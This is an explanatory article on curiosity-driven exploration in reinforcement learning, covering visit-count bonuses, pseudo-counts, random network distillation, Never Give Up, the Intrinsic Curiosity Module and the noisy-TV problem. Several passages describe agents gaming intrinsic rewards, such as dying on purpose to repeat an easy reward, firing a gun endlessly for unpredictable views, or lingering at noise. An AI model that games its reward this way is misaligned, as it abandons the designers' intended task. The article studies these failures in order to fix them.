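# Artificial curiosity: rewarding machines for expanding and compressing what they know

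## What is a curiosity drive, and why give one to a machine?

Artificial curiosity is a machine learning technique in which a system computes a reward from its own experience whenever it gains knowledge or finds a more efficient way to store and use the knowledge it already has. The reward does not depend on any outside task. Computer scientists have built such systems since 1990, mostly for settings where the task alone gives the system too little to learn from. They took the idea loosely from psychologists who wondered why animals explore when they are neither hungry nor in danger.

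Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An agent is a system that observes, acts, and can change how it acts based on the results. *Lecture 2* (Nagel, 2023), a philosopher's introduction to the subject, describes this process as a loop. The environment supplies an observation, such as the pixels of a video game. The agent picks an action using its policy, which is its rule for choosing what to do, and the action leads to a new observation. Sometimes the agent also receives a reward, a number that the learning algorithm tries to maximise over time. When a reward arrives, the algorithm raises its estimate of the value of the actions that led to it, and the policy favours those actions from then on.

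Task reward, or extrinsic reward, is a score that designers give an agent for doing what they want. To set it, they have to turn an abstract goal into a number (see the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Intrinsic reward is a score that the agent computes for itself, without an outside task.

Many agents also contain a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next, given its actions. In the design that Schmidhuber (2010) describes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, the world model only predicts and learns. A separate reinforcement learner gets a reward each time the predictions improve, so it learns to steer the agent towards experiences that improve them.

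### When reward hardly ever comes

The blind cliff walk is a toy problem that shows why a second reward can be useful. An agent starts at one end of a row of N states. In each state, one action moves it forward a state and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) estimates that finding it by random action takes around 2^N steps, which is about a thousand for N = 10 and about a billion for N = 30. Until then, every attempt scores zero however far the agent got, so the learning algorithm can't tell a near miss from an early fall.

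Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, poses the same kind of problem. To reach the first reward, a key, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. The chance of doing all this at random is the product of the chances of each part, and Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a standard learning algorithm called A3C still consistently scored 0 after more than 200 million frames, and the trained agent tended to die almost immediately.

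That zero is a little odd. Even if each action lasted four frames, a purely random player should have found the key about a hundred times in a run that long. So the late arrival of the first reward is probably not the only problem. A few scattered successes hardly change the policy, and a policy that has drifted towards quick deaths may well find the key less often than random play does.

Salimans and Chen solved this problem another way. They recorded one human playthrough and started their agent next to the key, then moved the starting point back a little each time the agent had mastered the rest. On the cliff walk, this reduces the number of steps needed from about 2^N to about N². In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reached 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the recording. But the method requires someone who already knows the way and a game that can restart from any saved moment, while curiosity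 is for cases where neither is available.

Not every learner needs a curiosity drive. Nagel gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess with no reward except for winning. A chess game averages 40 moves a side, so the result is never far off, and the whole board is in view. An animal, or a robot in a building, sees only a small part of its surroundings and may go a very long time between rewards.

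### Adding a second reward

The usual recipe, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives it, adds the two rewards together at every step:

r = r_task + β × r_intrinsic

Here β (beta) sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. With β = 0 the agent is an ordinary task learner, and as β grows, the task matters less.

Suppose an agent gets a task reward of 1 point for completing a 100-step route, while wandering elsewhere gives an intrinsic reward of 0.05 per step, weighted by β. Over 100 steps, wandering adds up to 5β points. At β = 0.1 that is half a point, so completing the route is better. At β = 1 it is 5 points, so the agent keeps wandering and never finishes the route. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers typically fix β in advance and tune it by hand, although its value can strongly affect learning and the right balance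 may differ between tasks, stages of training, and states.

Adding the two rewards together has another weakness. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, argue that it destabilizes credit assignment, the process of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. One likely reason is that intrinsic reward changes as the agent learns. The task reward for fetching a key stays the same, but the reward for learning about a room disappears once the agent has learned it. Schmidhuber says that any good reward-seeker must foresee this decline and act accordingly, but he concedes that traditional algorithms aren't guaranteed to do so.

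### Berlyne's curiosity

Designing an intrinsic reward means deciding what it should reward, and the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had worked on the animal version of that problem since the 1950s. Theorists before him mostly traced behaviour to hunger, sex, pain or fear, but these do not easily explain why monkeys will work for up to 19 hours at opening a door just to see into the next room. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article, defines curiosity as the discomfort of lacking a particular piece of information, which drives the animal to look for it. He calls this search specific exploration. In diversive exploration, a bored animal looks for roughly the right amount of stimulation from any source. Novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity govern much of this behaviour, and Berlyne calls them collative properties because each depends on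 comparing a stimulus with others, present or remembered. He thought information theory could help to measure them. In two of his experiments, people read literary quotations, each with a few possible authors and the number of schoolteachers who had supposedly picked each one. People were more curious when there were three candidates rather than two, and when the votes were evenly split rather than lopsided. Both changes increase uncertainty as information theory defines it. However, curiosity does not always rise with uncertainty. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, describe a trivia experiment in which people were least curious about answers they were sure of or had no clue about, and most curious about those they half knew.

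### Getting knowledge and keeping it cheaply

Berlyne used the word "epistemic" only for curiosity that aims at lasting knowledge, by which he meant stored information that can guide later behaviour. A machine's knowledge base has to be broad, covering everything the machine retains and can use: its world model, its records of what it has seen and done, and its library of skills or programs. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides intrinsic motivation into knowledge acquisition and skill learning, both of which add to the knowledge base.

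An agent can improve this store in two ways, which make up the two halves of the drive. It can act to get new data and learn from them, or it can find a way to store or use its existing knowledge more efficiently. Schmidhuber calls these "two ways of having fun". For example, a robot with recordings of a thousand doors could walk down the corridor to try an unfamiliar latch. It could also stay where it is and work out that nine hundred of the recordings show the same motion, so that one short routine can represent them all. An agent that only gathered data could pile up recordings it never makes sense of, while one that only reworked what it had would eventually run out of material.

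Both halves can be measured in bits. The surprisal of an observation is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it beforehand. An event assigned a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event assigned 1/8 has 3 bits, and an event assigned 1 has none.

Description length is the number of bits needed to store a model plus the data encoded with its help. If a small predictor correctly guesses all but 10 digits in a record of 1,000 ones and zeros, we only need to store the predictor and the positions of its 10 mistakes. Each position takes about 10 bits, so all 10 take about 100. If the predictor takes 50 bits, the whole record fits into about 150 bits, with nothing lost. The model's own length has to count because a predictor that had memorised the record would make no mistakes but would be about 1,000 bits long, so it would save nothing.

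The two measures are linked when a model gives probabilities instead of single guesses. A good code then uses about as many bits for each observation as its surprisal, so the length of the encoded data is about the sum of the surprisals. Compression progress, the reward at the centre of Schmidhuber's theory, is how much shorter the description of the same data becomes when the model improves.

### What more data can and cannot remove

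An observation can have high surprisal even when there is nothing to learn from it. Researchers divide uncertainty into an epistemic part, which comes from the learner's ignorance of the process behind the data, and an aleatoric part, which comes from randomness in the process itself. They are usually described as "reducible" and "irreducible" because more data would remove the first but not the second. An agent rewarded for plain surprise cannot tell them apart, so it can get stuck observing endless noise, which is known as the "noisy TV" problem.

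The line between the two parts depends on what the learner can measure and compute. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that extra measurements can shrink the supposedly irreducible part. For example, a coin toss looks less random to someone who has filmed the thumb that flips it. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes an ongoing disagreement between schools of thought about whether an error counts as irreducible if no amount of data would remove it within the learner's present class of models but a better class would. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical learner even though a very short program computes them all.

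Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, adds a third dependence, on where the data come from. Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a learner can look in two places. At place A it sees fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, and at place B it sees the bit. A million observations at A leave the learner as unsure of the bit as it was at the start, while one observation at B reveals it. The standard measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, because it is pure ignorance, but it doesn't fit the standard definition, because more data from A never reduces it. One could reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other. Young answers that this gives up the definition as it stands, since one now has to say which data the learner may collect.

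This seems to me the most useful of the three complications for a curious machine, because an agent, unlike a passive learner, can choose where to look. If a fraction η of a passive learner's data comes from B, its wait for an answer grows as 1/η, so it waits about a thousand observations when one in a thousand comes from B, whereas an agent can go to B directly.

### Three screens

A small example lets us compare rewards by arithmetic. It borrows from Schmidhuber, who contrasts a dark room, a screen of white noise, and data with an undiscovered pattern. An agent faces three screens, each showing one bit per step.

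- The blank screen always shows 0, and the agent's model already predicts this perfectly.
- The static screen shows the flips of a fair coin, with no hidden program behind them.
- The pattern screen repeats a sequence of 8 bits that the agent does not know at the outset.

The agent knows that the cycle has length 8, which keeps the arithmetic simple. On the static and pattern screens, it keeps a separate tally for each of the eight positions and forecasts by Laplace's rule. If it has seen n bits at a position and k of them were 1s, it gives the next bit there a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. With no data, the forecast is 1/2. On the pattern screen, each position always shows the same bit, so the probability assigned to the correct bit rises to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and the surprisal falls.

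| Cycle watched | Blank | Static (on average) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0 | 1.085 | 0.585 |
| 3rd | 0 | 1.104 | 0.415 |
| 4th | 0 | 1.103 | 0.322 |

*Surprisal in bits per step.*

The static column rises slightly above 1 before sinking back towards 1. If a position happens to have shown two 1s, the forecast probability of another 1 is 3/4, but the coin still comes up 0 half the time. A lucky run can push the surprisal below 1 for a while, but no forecast can keep it below 1 on average.

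Over 100 cycles, or 800 bits, the surprisals on the pattern screen add up to about 53 bits. On static they add up to at least 800 on average. The pattern can be described in fewer than 53 bits, since "repeat these eight bits" takes 8 bits plus the bits needed to state the rule and the number of repeats. An agent that has watched for long enough can therefore still compress what it has seen further, even when it has nothing left to find out.

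None of the screens gives any task reward, so the intrinsic reward alone determines where the agent looks. Which screen will it watch, and for how long, if it is rewarded for watching whatever it has seen least often? What if the reward is instead the surprisal of each new bit, the fall in surprisal from one cycle to the next, or the number of bits by which a better model shortens the record of what the agent has already seen?

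## How can an agent be rewarded for novelty?

The simplest novelty bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. On its nth visit to a state, the agent receives an intrinsic reward of β/√n. The reward is therefore β on the first visit, β/2 on the fourth, and β/10 on the hundredth.

The square root comes from statistics, where the error in an average of n noisy payoffs is typically proportional to 1/√n. Suppose slot machine A has paid 0.50 on average over 100 plays, and machine B has paid 0.40 over 4 plays. The average for B is then about five times as uncertain as the average for A. Adding 0.5/√n to each as an allowance for error gives 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B, so the player should try B again. If B still averages 0.40 after 25 plays, its total falls to 0.50, and the player should go back to A.

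Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why it makes sense to pick the highest total every time. If the allowance on the chosen machine is small, its true payoff must be close to the best available. If the allowance is large, playing the machine shrinks it. They extend the idea to environments with many states, where an action also affects where the agent ends up. The bonus then becomes part of the long-run value of a state, which Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, write as:

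V(x) = max over a of [ R̂(x,a) + γ E[V(x′)] + β/√N(x,a) ]

Here V(x) is the value of state x, R̂(x,a) is the average reward so far for action a in that state, x′ is the state that follows, and N(x,a) is the number of times the agent has taken that action there. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count a little less. Since V(x′) includes the bonuses further on, the agent will cross ten familiar rooms to reach an unfamiliar one.

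Strehl and Littman prove that an agent following this rule learns efficiently even in the worst case. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which the agent falls more than ε short of the best possible value is below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Random action needs about 2^N steps to cross the blind cliff walk, whereas this bound grows only polynomially with N. The theorem doesn't limit when the bad steps occur, because an agent may reach some part of its world very late.

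A bonus that shrinks faster than this can fail because the agent explores too little. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at a fixed multiple of 1/n can give the same guarantee.

### Counting pictures that never repeat

Counting visits to each state only helps if the agent returns to the same state, and video game screens rarely repeat exactly. Bellemare and colleagues reduced each Atari frame to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still leaves 8^1764 possible pictures, or about 10^1593. A single moving skull can make a familiar room a new picture. When nearly every picture is new, the agent gets the full bonus for almost all of them, so the bonus no longer guides its exploration.

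Their remedy is the pseudo-count, which gives a picture credit for its resemblance to earlier ones. It relies on a density model, which assigns each picture a probability based on the pictures so far. Theirs predicts each pixel from a few of its neighbours and multiplies the probabilities together. To find the pseudo-count of a picture, the program notes its probability ρ, trains the model on the picture once, and notes the new probability ρ′. It then works out what visit count would explain the rise. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal N̂/n̂, meaning N̂ visits out of n̂, and one more visit would make it (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving the two equations gives:

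N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a picture has a probability of 1%. If showing it to the agent once more raises that to 2%, the pseudo-count is 0.98, so the picture is about as familiar as something the agent has seen once. If the probability only rises to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99.

Bellemare and colleagues tried this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true number of visits, so it's better read as a measure of relative familiarity.

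The density model must also meet two conditions. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), training on a picture should never lower its probability, and the model's learning rate must fall over time. If training lowers the probability, the formula can give a negative count. If the learning rate stayed constant, the pseudo-count would stop growing no matter how often the agent saw the picture.

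### Copying a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, get by without a density model. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks, each of which turns a picture into a list of numbers. The target network has random weights that never change. Its output means nothing, but the same picture always produces the same output. The predictor network trains on the pictures the agent meets, learning to reproduce the target's output. The bonus for a picture x is the squared difference between the predictor's output f̂(x) and the target's output f(x):

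r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error is a sign that a picture is unfamiliar. Randomness doesn't add to the error, because the correct answer depends only on the picture. Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by training a predictor on a mixture of zeros and a second digit. The more examples of the second digit they included, the smaller the predictor's error was on new examples of that digit.

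The predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, after which nothing would look new. Burda and colleagues report that ordinary training did not overgeneralise in this way in the digit test, but that test was small. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND: the bonus fades as the predictor adapts, and the random network needs suitable initial weights. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses another fault, inconsistent bonuses, by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution.

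Burda and colleagues also let the agent count the novelty it expects to find after "game over". Suppose a player tries a tricky jump towards a suspected secret room. If she dies, she can try again, so she loses only the time it takes to get back. An agent that expected no more novelty after death would be too cautious to try. But if the agent also counted the task score it expected after death, it could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose, and repeat. They therefore estimate future novelty and future score separately, cut off only the score at death, and add the two estimates.

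### Novelty within one episode

With any of these bonuses, a place that has become familiar stays familiar permanently. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Never Give Up* that the agent then gets no encouragement to return, even if it could still learn more from there. For example, once an agent has explored behind three of the ten doors in a hallway, the hallway itself earns it almost nothing, although the agent must go through it to reach the other seven rooms. Episodic novelty corrects this by using a memory that the agent wipes at the start of each episode, usually one play of the game, so the hallway counts as new again each time.

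*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) defines an observation as new if the agent would need more than k steps to reach it from anything in memory. The agent cannot look up these distances, so a network learns from the agent's own history to estimate them. Pairs of observations at most k steps apart serve as examples of "near", and pairs much further apart as examples of "far". An observation far from everything in memory earns the agent a bonus and is added to memory.

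The reachability bonus also keeps an agent from earning rewards by repeating an action with unpredictable results. In the 3D mazes that Savinov and colleagues used, an agent rewarded for prediction errors kept firing its gun until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the view unpredictably. The reachability bonus doesn't treat the view after a shot as new, because it is only one step away from the view before it. In mazes where the agent never starts in the same room as the goal, each arrival at the goal was worth 10 points. The agent scored 8.6 with no bonus, 11.2 with the prediction-error bonus, 24.7 with the reachability bonus, and 40.5 when the reachability network kept training alongside the policy.

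Never Give Up combines novelty within the episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime:

r_intrinsic = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The episodic part is roughly 1/√n again, where n is now a soft count of similar moments earlier in the episode. The factor α is the RND error, rescaled so that an average error gives 1. The limits keep the multiplier between 1 and 5, so a picture the agent has never seen before can earn up to five times the episodic bonus, while familiarity from earlier episodes cannot reduce that bonus. A bonus that never fades would keep distracting the agent from the task, so the full version learns 32 policies at once, with values of β from 0 to 0.3, and uses the β = 0 policy when playing for score.

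### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

Three of these methods made their names on Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms. An average human scores 4,753.

| Method | Mean score | Without the bonus | Rooms reached | Frames of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,439 | close to 0 for most earlier agents | 15, against 2 without the bonus (at 50 million frames) | 100 million |
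| RND (2018) | 8,152 | 2,497 | often 22, by the best agent | about 2 billion |
| Never Give Up (2020) | about 10,400 | about 2,300 | about 25 per episode, in a variant with hand-made states | 35 billion |

Single runs went higher. One pseudo-count run reached 6,600 points, and one RND run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

Scores rise from row to row partly because of extra training, since the last agent trained on 350 times as many frames as the first. By 2018 an ordinary learner with no bonus scored 2,497, slightly more than the 2,461 that the pseudo-count agent had averaged after 50 million frames. Comparisons within each paper are fairer, and in those the bonus more than tripled the score for RND and more than quadrupled it for Never Give Up. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on novelty alone, without access to the score. These agents consistently found more than half the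 rooms, and one found 21, which is good evidence that the bonus itself drives the exploration.

The learning algorithm also matters. When Bellemare and colleagues added their bonus to A3C, the agent averaged only 142.5 points after 200 million frames, or 1,127 when losing a life did not end the episode.

Episodic novelty did little to raise the score in this game. Never Give Up scored 10,400 with its RND factor and about 3,000 without it, but its base learner also scored 10,400 with RND alone. In Pitfall!, another Atari game with rare rewards, Never Give Up averaged 8,400, while the base learner with RND scored about zero.

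Burda and colleagues found that RND's novelty bonus gave their agent too little incentive to save keys in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the final room lies behind two locked doors. To reach it, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points at once. The agent therefore found this strategy only rarely, and by chance.

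### What counts as new?

The agent's bonuses depend heavily on what it treats as a state, as the three screens show. Suppose a state is the last 16 bits on the screen the agent is watching. The blank screen then has 1 state, the pattern screen has 8 (one for each point in its cycle), and the static screen has 2^16, or 65,536. With β = 1, the agent earns about 0.71 per step on its second pass through the pattern. On the static screen, it earns almost 1 per step at first, and the bonus takes roughly 90,000 steps to fall to 0.71. An agent that goes wherever the next bonus is highest will leave the blank screen almost at once, leave the pattern after a single cycle, and settle on the static.

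Other definitions of a state give other results. The table assumes that the pattern contains four 1s and four 0s.

| What the agent counts | Blank | Static | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings of 16 bits | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Pseudo-counts, treating the 16 bits as independent | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| The latest bit | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Which screen is on | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

*Approximate bonus for the next step after 800 steps at that screen, with β = 1.*

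The pseudo-count row shows the effect of generalisation. After 800 steps of static, the density model has learned that each bit is a 1 about half the time. One more string barely changes that estimate, so every string gets a pseudo-count of about 50, even if it has never appeared. But the model cannot distinguish the static from the pattern, and the pattern has no advantage in any of the four rows.

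Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a maze whose walls change colour at random on every step. RND agents learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode, but they did not explore. Stepping back and forth between two squares was enough to keep giving them new pictures. Never Give Up explored the maze because it compares pictures using a network trained to infer the agent's action from two consecutive frames. Wall colours don't help with that task, so the network can ignore them. On the three screens, the agent's actions only affect which screen it sees, so this representation should give something like the bottom row of the table.

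A representation can also leave out too much. For Montezuma's Revenge, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues replaced the learned representation with the player's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held, and made the episodic memory last for three episodes. The agent then tried a different combination of keys and doors in each episode, and its score rose from about 14,660 in the first to about 34,040 in the third. They didn't see this variety with the learned representation, presumably because it carried too weak a signal of how many keys the agent held. So the agent's trouble with saving keys came at least partly from what it counted as a different situation.

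### Novelty without learning

Even with a good representation, the bonus β/√n depends only on the visit count n, so an agent whose world model never changed would earn the same bonus for the same visits as one that learned from each. After 90,000 steps of static, the agent has collected a large reward but still can't predict the next bit better than chance. In RND, the predictor does learn, but only the output of a meaningless random function.

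Burda and colleagues saw related behavior in their trained agents. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. This rarity keeps the bonus high, even if the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

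Bellemare and colleagues prove a link between novelty and information gain, which is how much an observation changes a model's beliefs. For density models that weigh many hypotheses against each other, the gain is never more than 1/N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count, so such a model can learn very little from a very familiar picture. A low pseudo-count allows a large information gain but does not guarantee one. Even a large gain may not improve the agent's predictions of what its actions will do, because the model's beliefs are only about which pictures tend to appear.

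## Why does an agent rewarded for surprise get stuck on noise?

An agent rewarded for surprise gets a reward whenever its world model predicts badly. Unlike a reward based on visit counts, this reward depends on what the model has learned, and it disappears wherever the predictions become accurate. The first curious controllers worked this way. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed a design in which the reward for the controller, which chooses the actions, grows with the world model's errors. The controller therefore looks for situations that the model cannot yet predict, and the model then trains on them.

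Rewarding prediction error only works if the errors fall with practice. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber noted that earlier systems ignored how reliable their predictions were in an uncertain environment, and he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead, which is now known as learning progress. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested the original error reward in a simulated world where some cells change at random. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for error had a considerably higher mean model error than an agent that moved at random, which scored 2.35.

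### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Prediction error nevertheless became popular again as a reward, partly because Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, knew of no practical way to measure learning progress. They kept the error reward but changed what the agent has to predict. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of every leaf, so its error in predicting pixels stays high. They argue that an agent should be curious about things it can control and things that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but not about things like the leaves, which it can't control and which don't affect it.

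Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) tries to make this distinction automatically. After each action, it goes through four steps:

1. An encoder turns the pictures before and after the action, s and s′, into two lists of numbers called features, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model looks at both lists and guesses which action the agent took.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and the actual action, and predicts the features of the next picture, φ̂(s′).
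4. The agent receives the forward model's error as its reward, scaled by a constant η:

r_intrinsic = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The inverse model trains the encoder, as in Never Give Up. If a wall looks closer than before, the agent probably moved forward, so the encoder needs to describe the wall. It can leave out the leaves, which then add nothing to the forward model's error. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) notes that the encoder learns only from the inverse model's errors. If it were also trained to reduce the forward model's error, it could give every picture the same features, and the reward would be zero everywhere.

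Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a 3D maze of nine rooms, with one reward 270 steps from the start. A3C alone never learned to reach it, while A3C with the module reached it every time. The module still achieved a perfect score when they replaced 40% of the picture with white noise. A version that predicted raw pixels solved the clean maze but struggled with the noise. In Super Mario Bros., with no reward from the game, the curious agent got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It stopped at a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. Because it never saw the far side, it got no reward from prediction errors there.

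### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the same kind of reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong, and two 3D mazes. In most tests the agents had no task reward. They also had no "game over" signal, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for instance, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

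With features from an inverse model, the curious agents scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, or about 71% by the appendix's count, which covers most of the training period. A random player is easy to beat, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random. More impressively, one agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., and a pair of curious Pong players kept up such long rallies that the emulator broke down.

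Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to put new sights where they want players to go. In Breakout, each hit removes a brick and leaves a less familiar arrangement, whereas losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent already predicts well. A curious agent is therefore rewarded for hitting bricks and staying alive, which also raises its score.

The choice of features mattered less than one might expect. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, but an agent using an encoder with fixed random weights beat a random player in 70% of the games. Inverse-model features beat those random features in only 55%. Atari games contain little noise, so they are a weak test of ICM's filter.

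### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues tested noise directly in a maze with a task reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. An agent without curiosity never found this room, while a curious agent typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They report that this "drastically slows down learning", whether the features came from an inverse model or a random network. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough. Because the task reward gave agents a reason to leave the television, the experiment shows that noise can strongly distract an agent, but not that the agent can never escape it.

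ICM had ignored white noise but failed here because the agent triggered the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes this kind of noise from noise that is already in the environment. The white noise didn't depend on the agent's actions. But if the television changes channel only when the agent presses the button, a new picture reveals which action the agent took. The encoder processes each picture separately, so the inverse model can only detect a change of channel if the features differ between channels. The forward model must then predict the features of a channel chosen at random, which it can't do.

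The same problem arises with the three screens. Suppose the static screen flips its coin only when the agent presses a button and otherwise keeps showing the same bit. A change in the bit then means that the agent pressed the button, so the bit helps the encoder infer the action and the encoder keeps it. The pattern screen changes by itself, so its bits don't help infer the action and the encoder can drop them. The filter then keeps the noise and removes the only screen with something to learn.

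An agent can be vulnerable to noise even when the inverse model doesn't need the noisy detail. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. An encoder only has to register that the frame is a photograph to recognise this action, yet ICM's features still left the agent vulnerable. Pathak and colleagues argue that the encoder has no incentive to keep irrelevant detail, but its training doesn't penalise keeping it.

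### Surprise is information plus noise

A short calculation shows why any reward for surprise has this weakness. Let h be everything the agent has seen so far, s its next observation, and θ (theta) the true rules of its world, which it doesn't know. The agent predicts s with probability p(s|h), an average over all the rules it still considers possible. If it knew the rules, it would use p(s|h,θ) instead. For any s and θ, the surprisal splits into two parts:

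−log p(s|h) = log [p(s|h,θ) / p(s|h)] − log p(s|h,θ)

This holds because the two p(s|h,θ) terms cancel. Now average both sides over the rules and observations that the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The first part becomes the expected information gain about the rules. The second becomes the surprisal that would remain even if the agent knew the rules, called the irreducible entropy:

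expected surprisal = information gain + irreducible entropy

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove this for an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The first term disappears as the agent learns the rules, but the entropy remains.

For example, suppose an agent faces a screen that is equally likely to be blank or static. It gives the next bit a 1/4 chance of being a 1, so its expected surprisal is 0.81 bits. If it knew which screen it had, its expected surprisal would be 0 bits for blank and 1 bit for static, or 0.5 bits on average. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.31 bits. If a 1 then appears, the agent knows that the screen is static. It should leave because it has nothing more to learn, but its expected reward, the surprisal of the next bit, rises to 1 bit.

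The table applies the identity to an agent that knows what kind of screen it is watching but does not know the eight bits of the pattern.

| Screen | Information gain | Irreducible entropy | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern, first cycle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern, later cycles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static, every cycle | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Bits per step.*

During the first cycle, the pattern and static give the same reward. After that, only static gives any. With Laplace's rule, the reward for the pattern fades more gradually, to about 0.014 bits per step by the hundredth cycle. If β = 0.1, watching static for 100 steps earns about 10 points, compared with 1 point for the 100-step route in the earlier example. The agent will therefore stay at the screen, and more training won't change that.

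The identity also covers squared error, which amounts to surprisal when the model assumes a bell curve of fixed width. The part that remains is then the variance of the noise. For static made of random 0s and 1s, the best constant guess is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step.

Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, too limited a model, or a partial view of the environment can also keep errors from ever falling.

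### Choosing better features

One remedy is to find features that leave out the noise but keep what the agent could learn. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses features that reflect how observations relate in time. In a grid world of 256 × 256 squares with a noisy region, its agent still visited every square. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how long the agent stayed in the noise. Such features also leave out noise only if it is useless for the task used to train them, and a remote control can break this assumption.

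An agent distracted by noise can even appear to explore more of its environment. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with one trained to reach a given goal, in a grid where one room contained a noisy television. The RND agent covered 91% of the possible states, against 36% for the other agent, but many of those states differed only in what the television showed. The RND agent also spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as the other agent did. As in the maze with changing wall colours, an endless supply of new pictures can keep RND's error high.

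### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues leave the noise in the prediction and try to remove it from the reward. Their network has two outputs for each pixel: a prediction ŝ of its next value, and an estimate σ̂² of how much that value varies unpredictably. The reward, averaged over all pixels, is:

r_intrinsic = (s − ŝ)² − η × σ̂²

The network learns both outputs by minimising (s − ŝ)²/(2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂². A larger σ̂² reduces the penalty for an error but increases the logarithmic term, which discourages the network from treating everything as noise. With λ = 1, the best σ̂² is the average squared error. On static, the squared error and σ̂² both settle at 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero.

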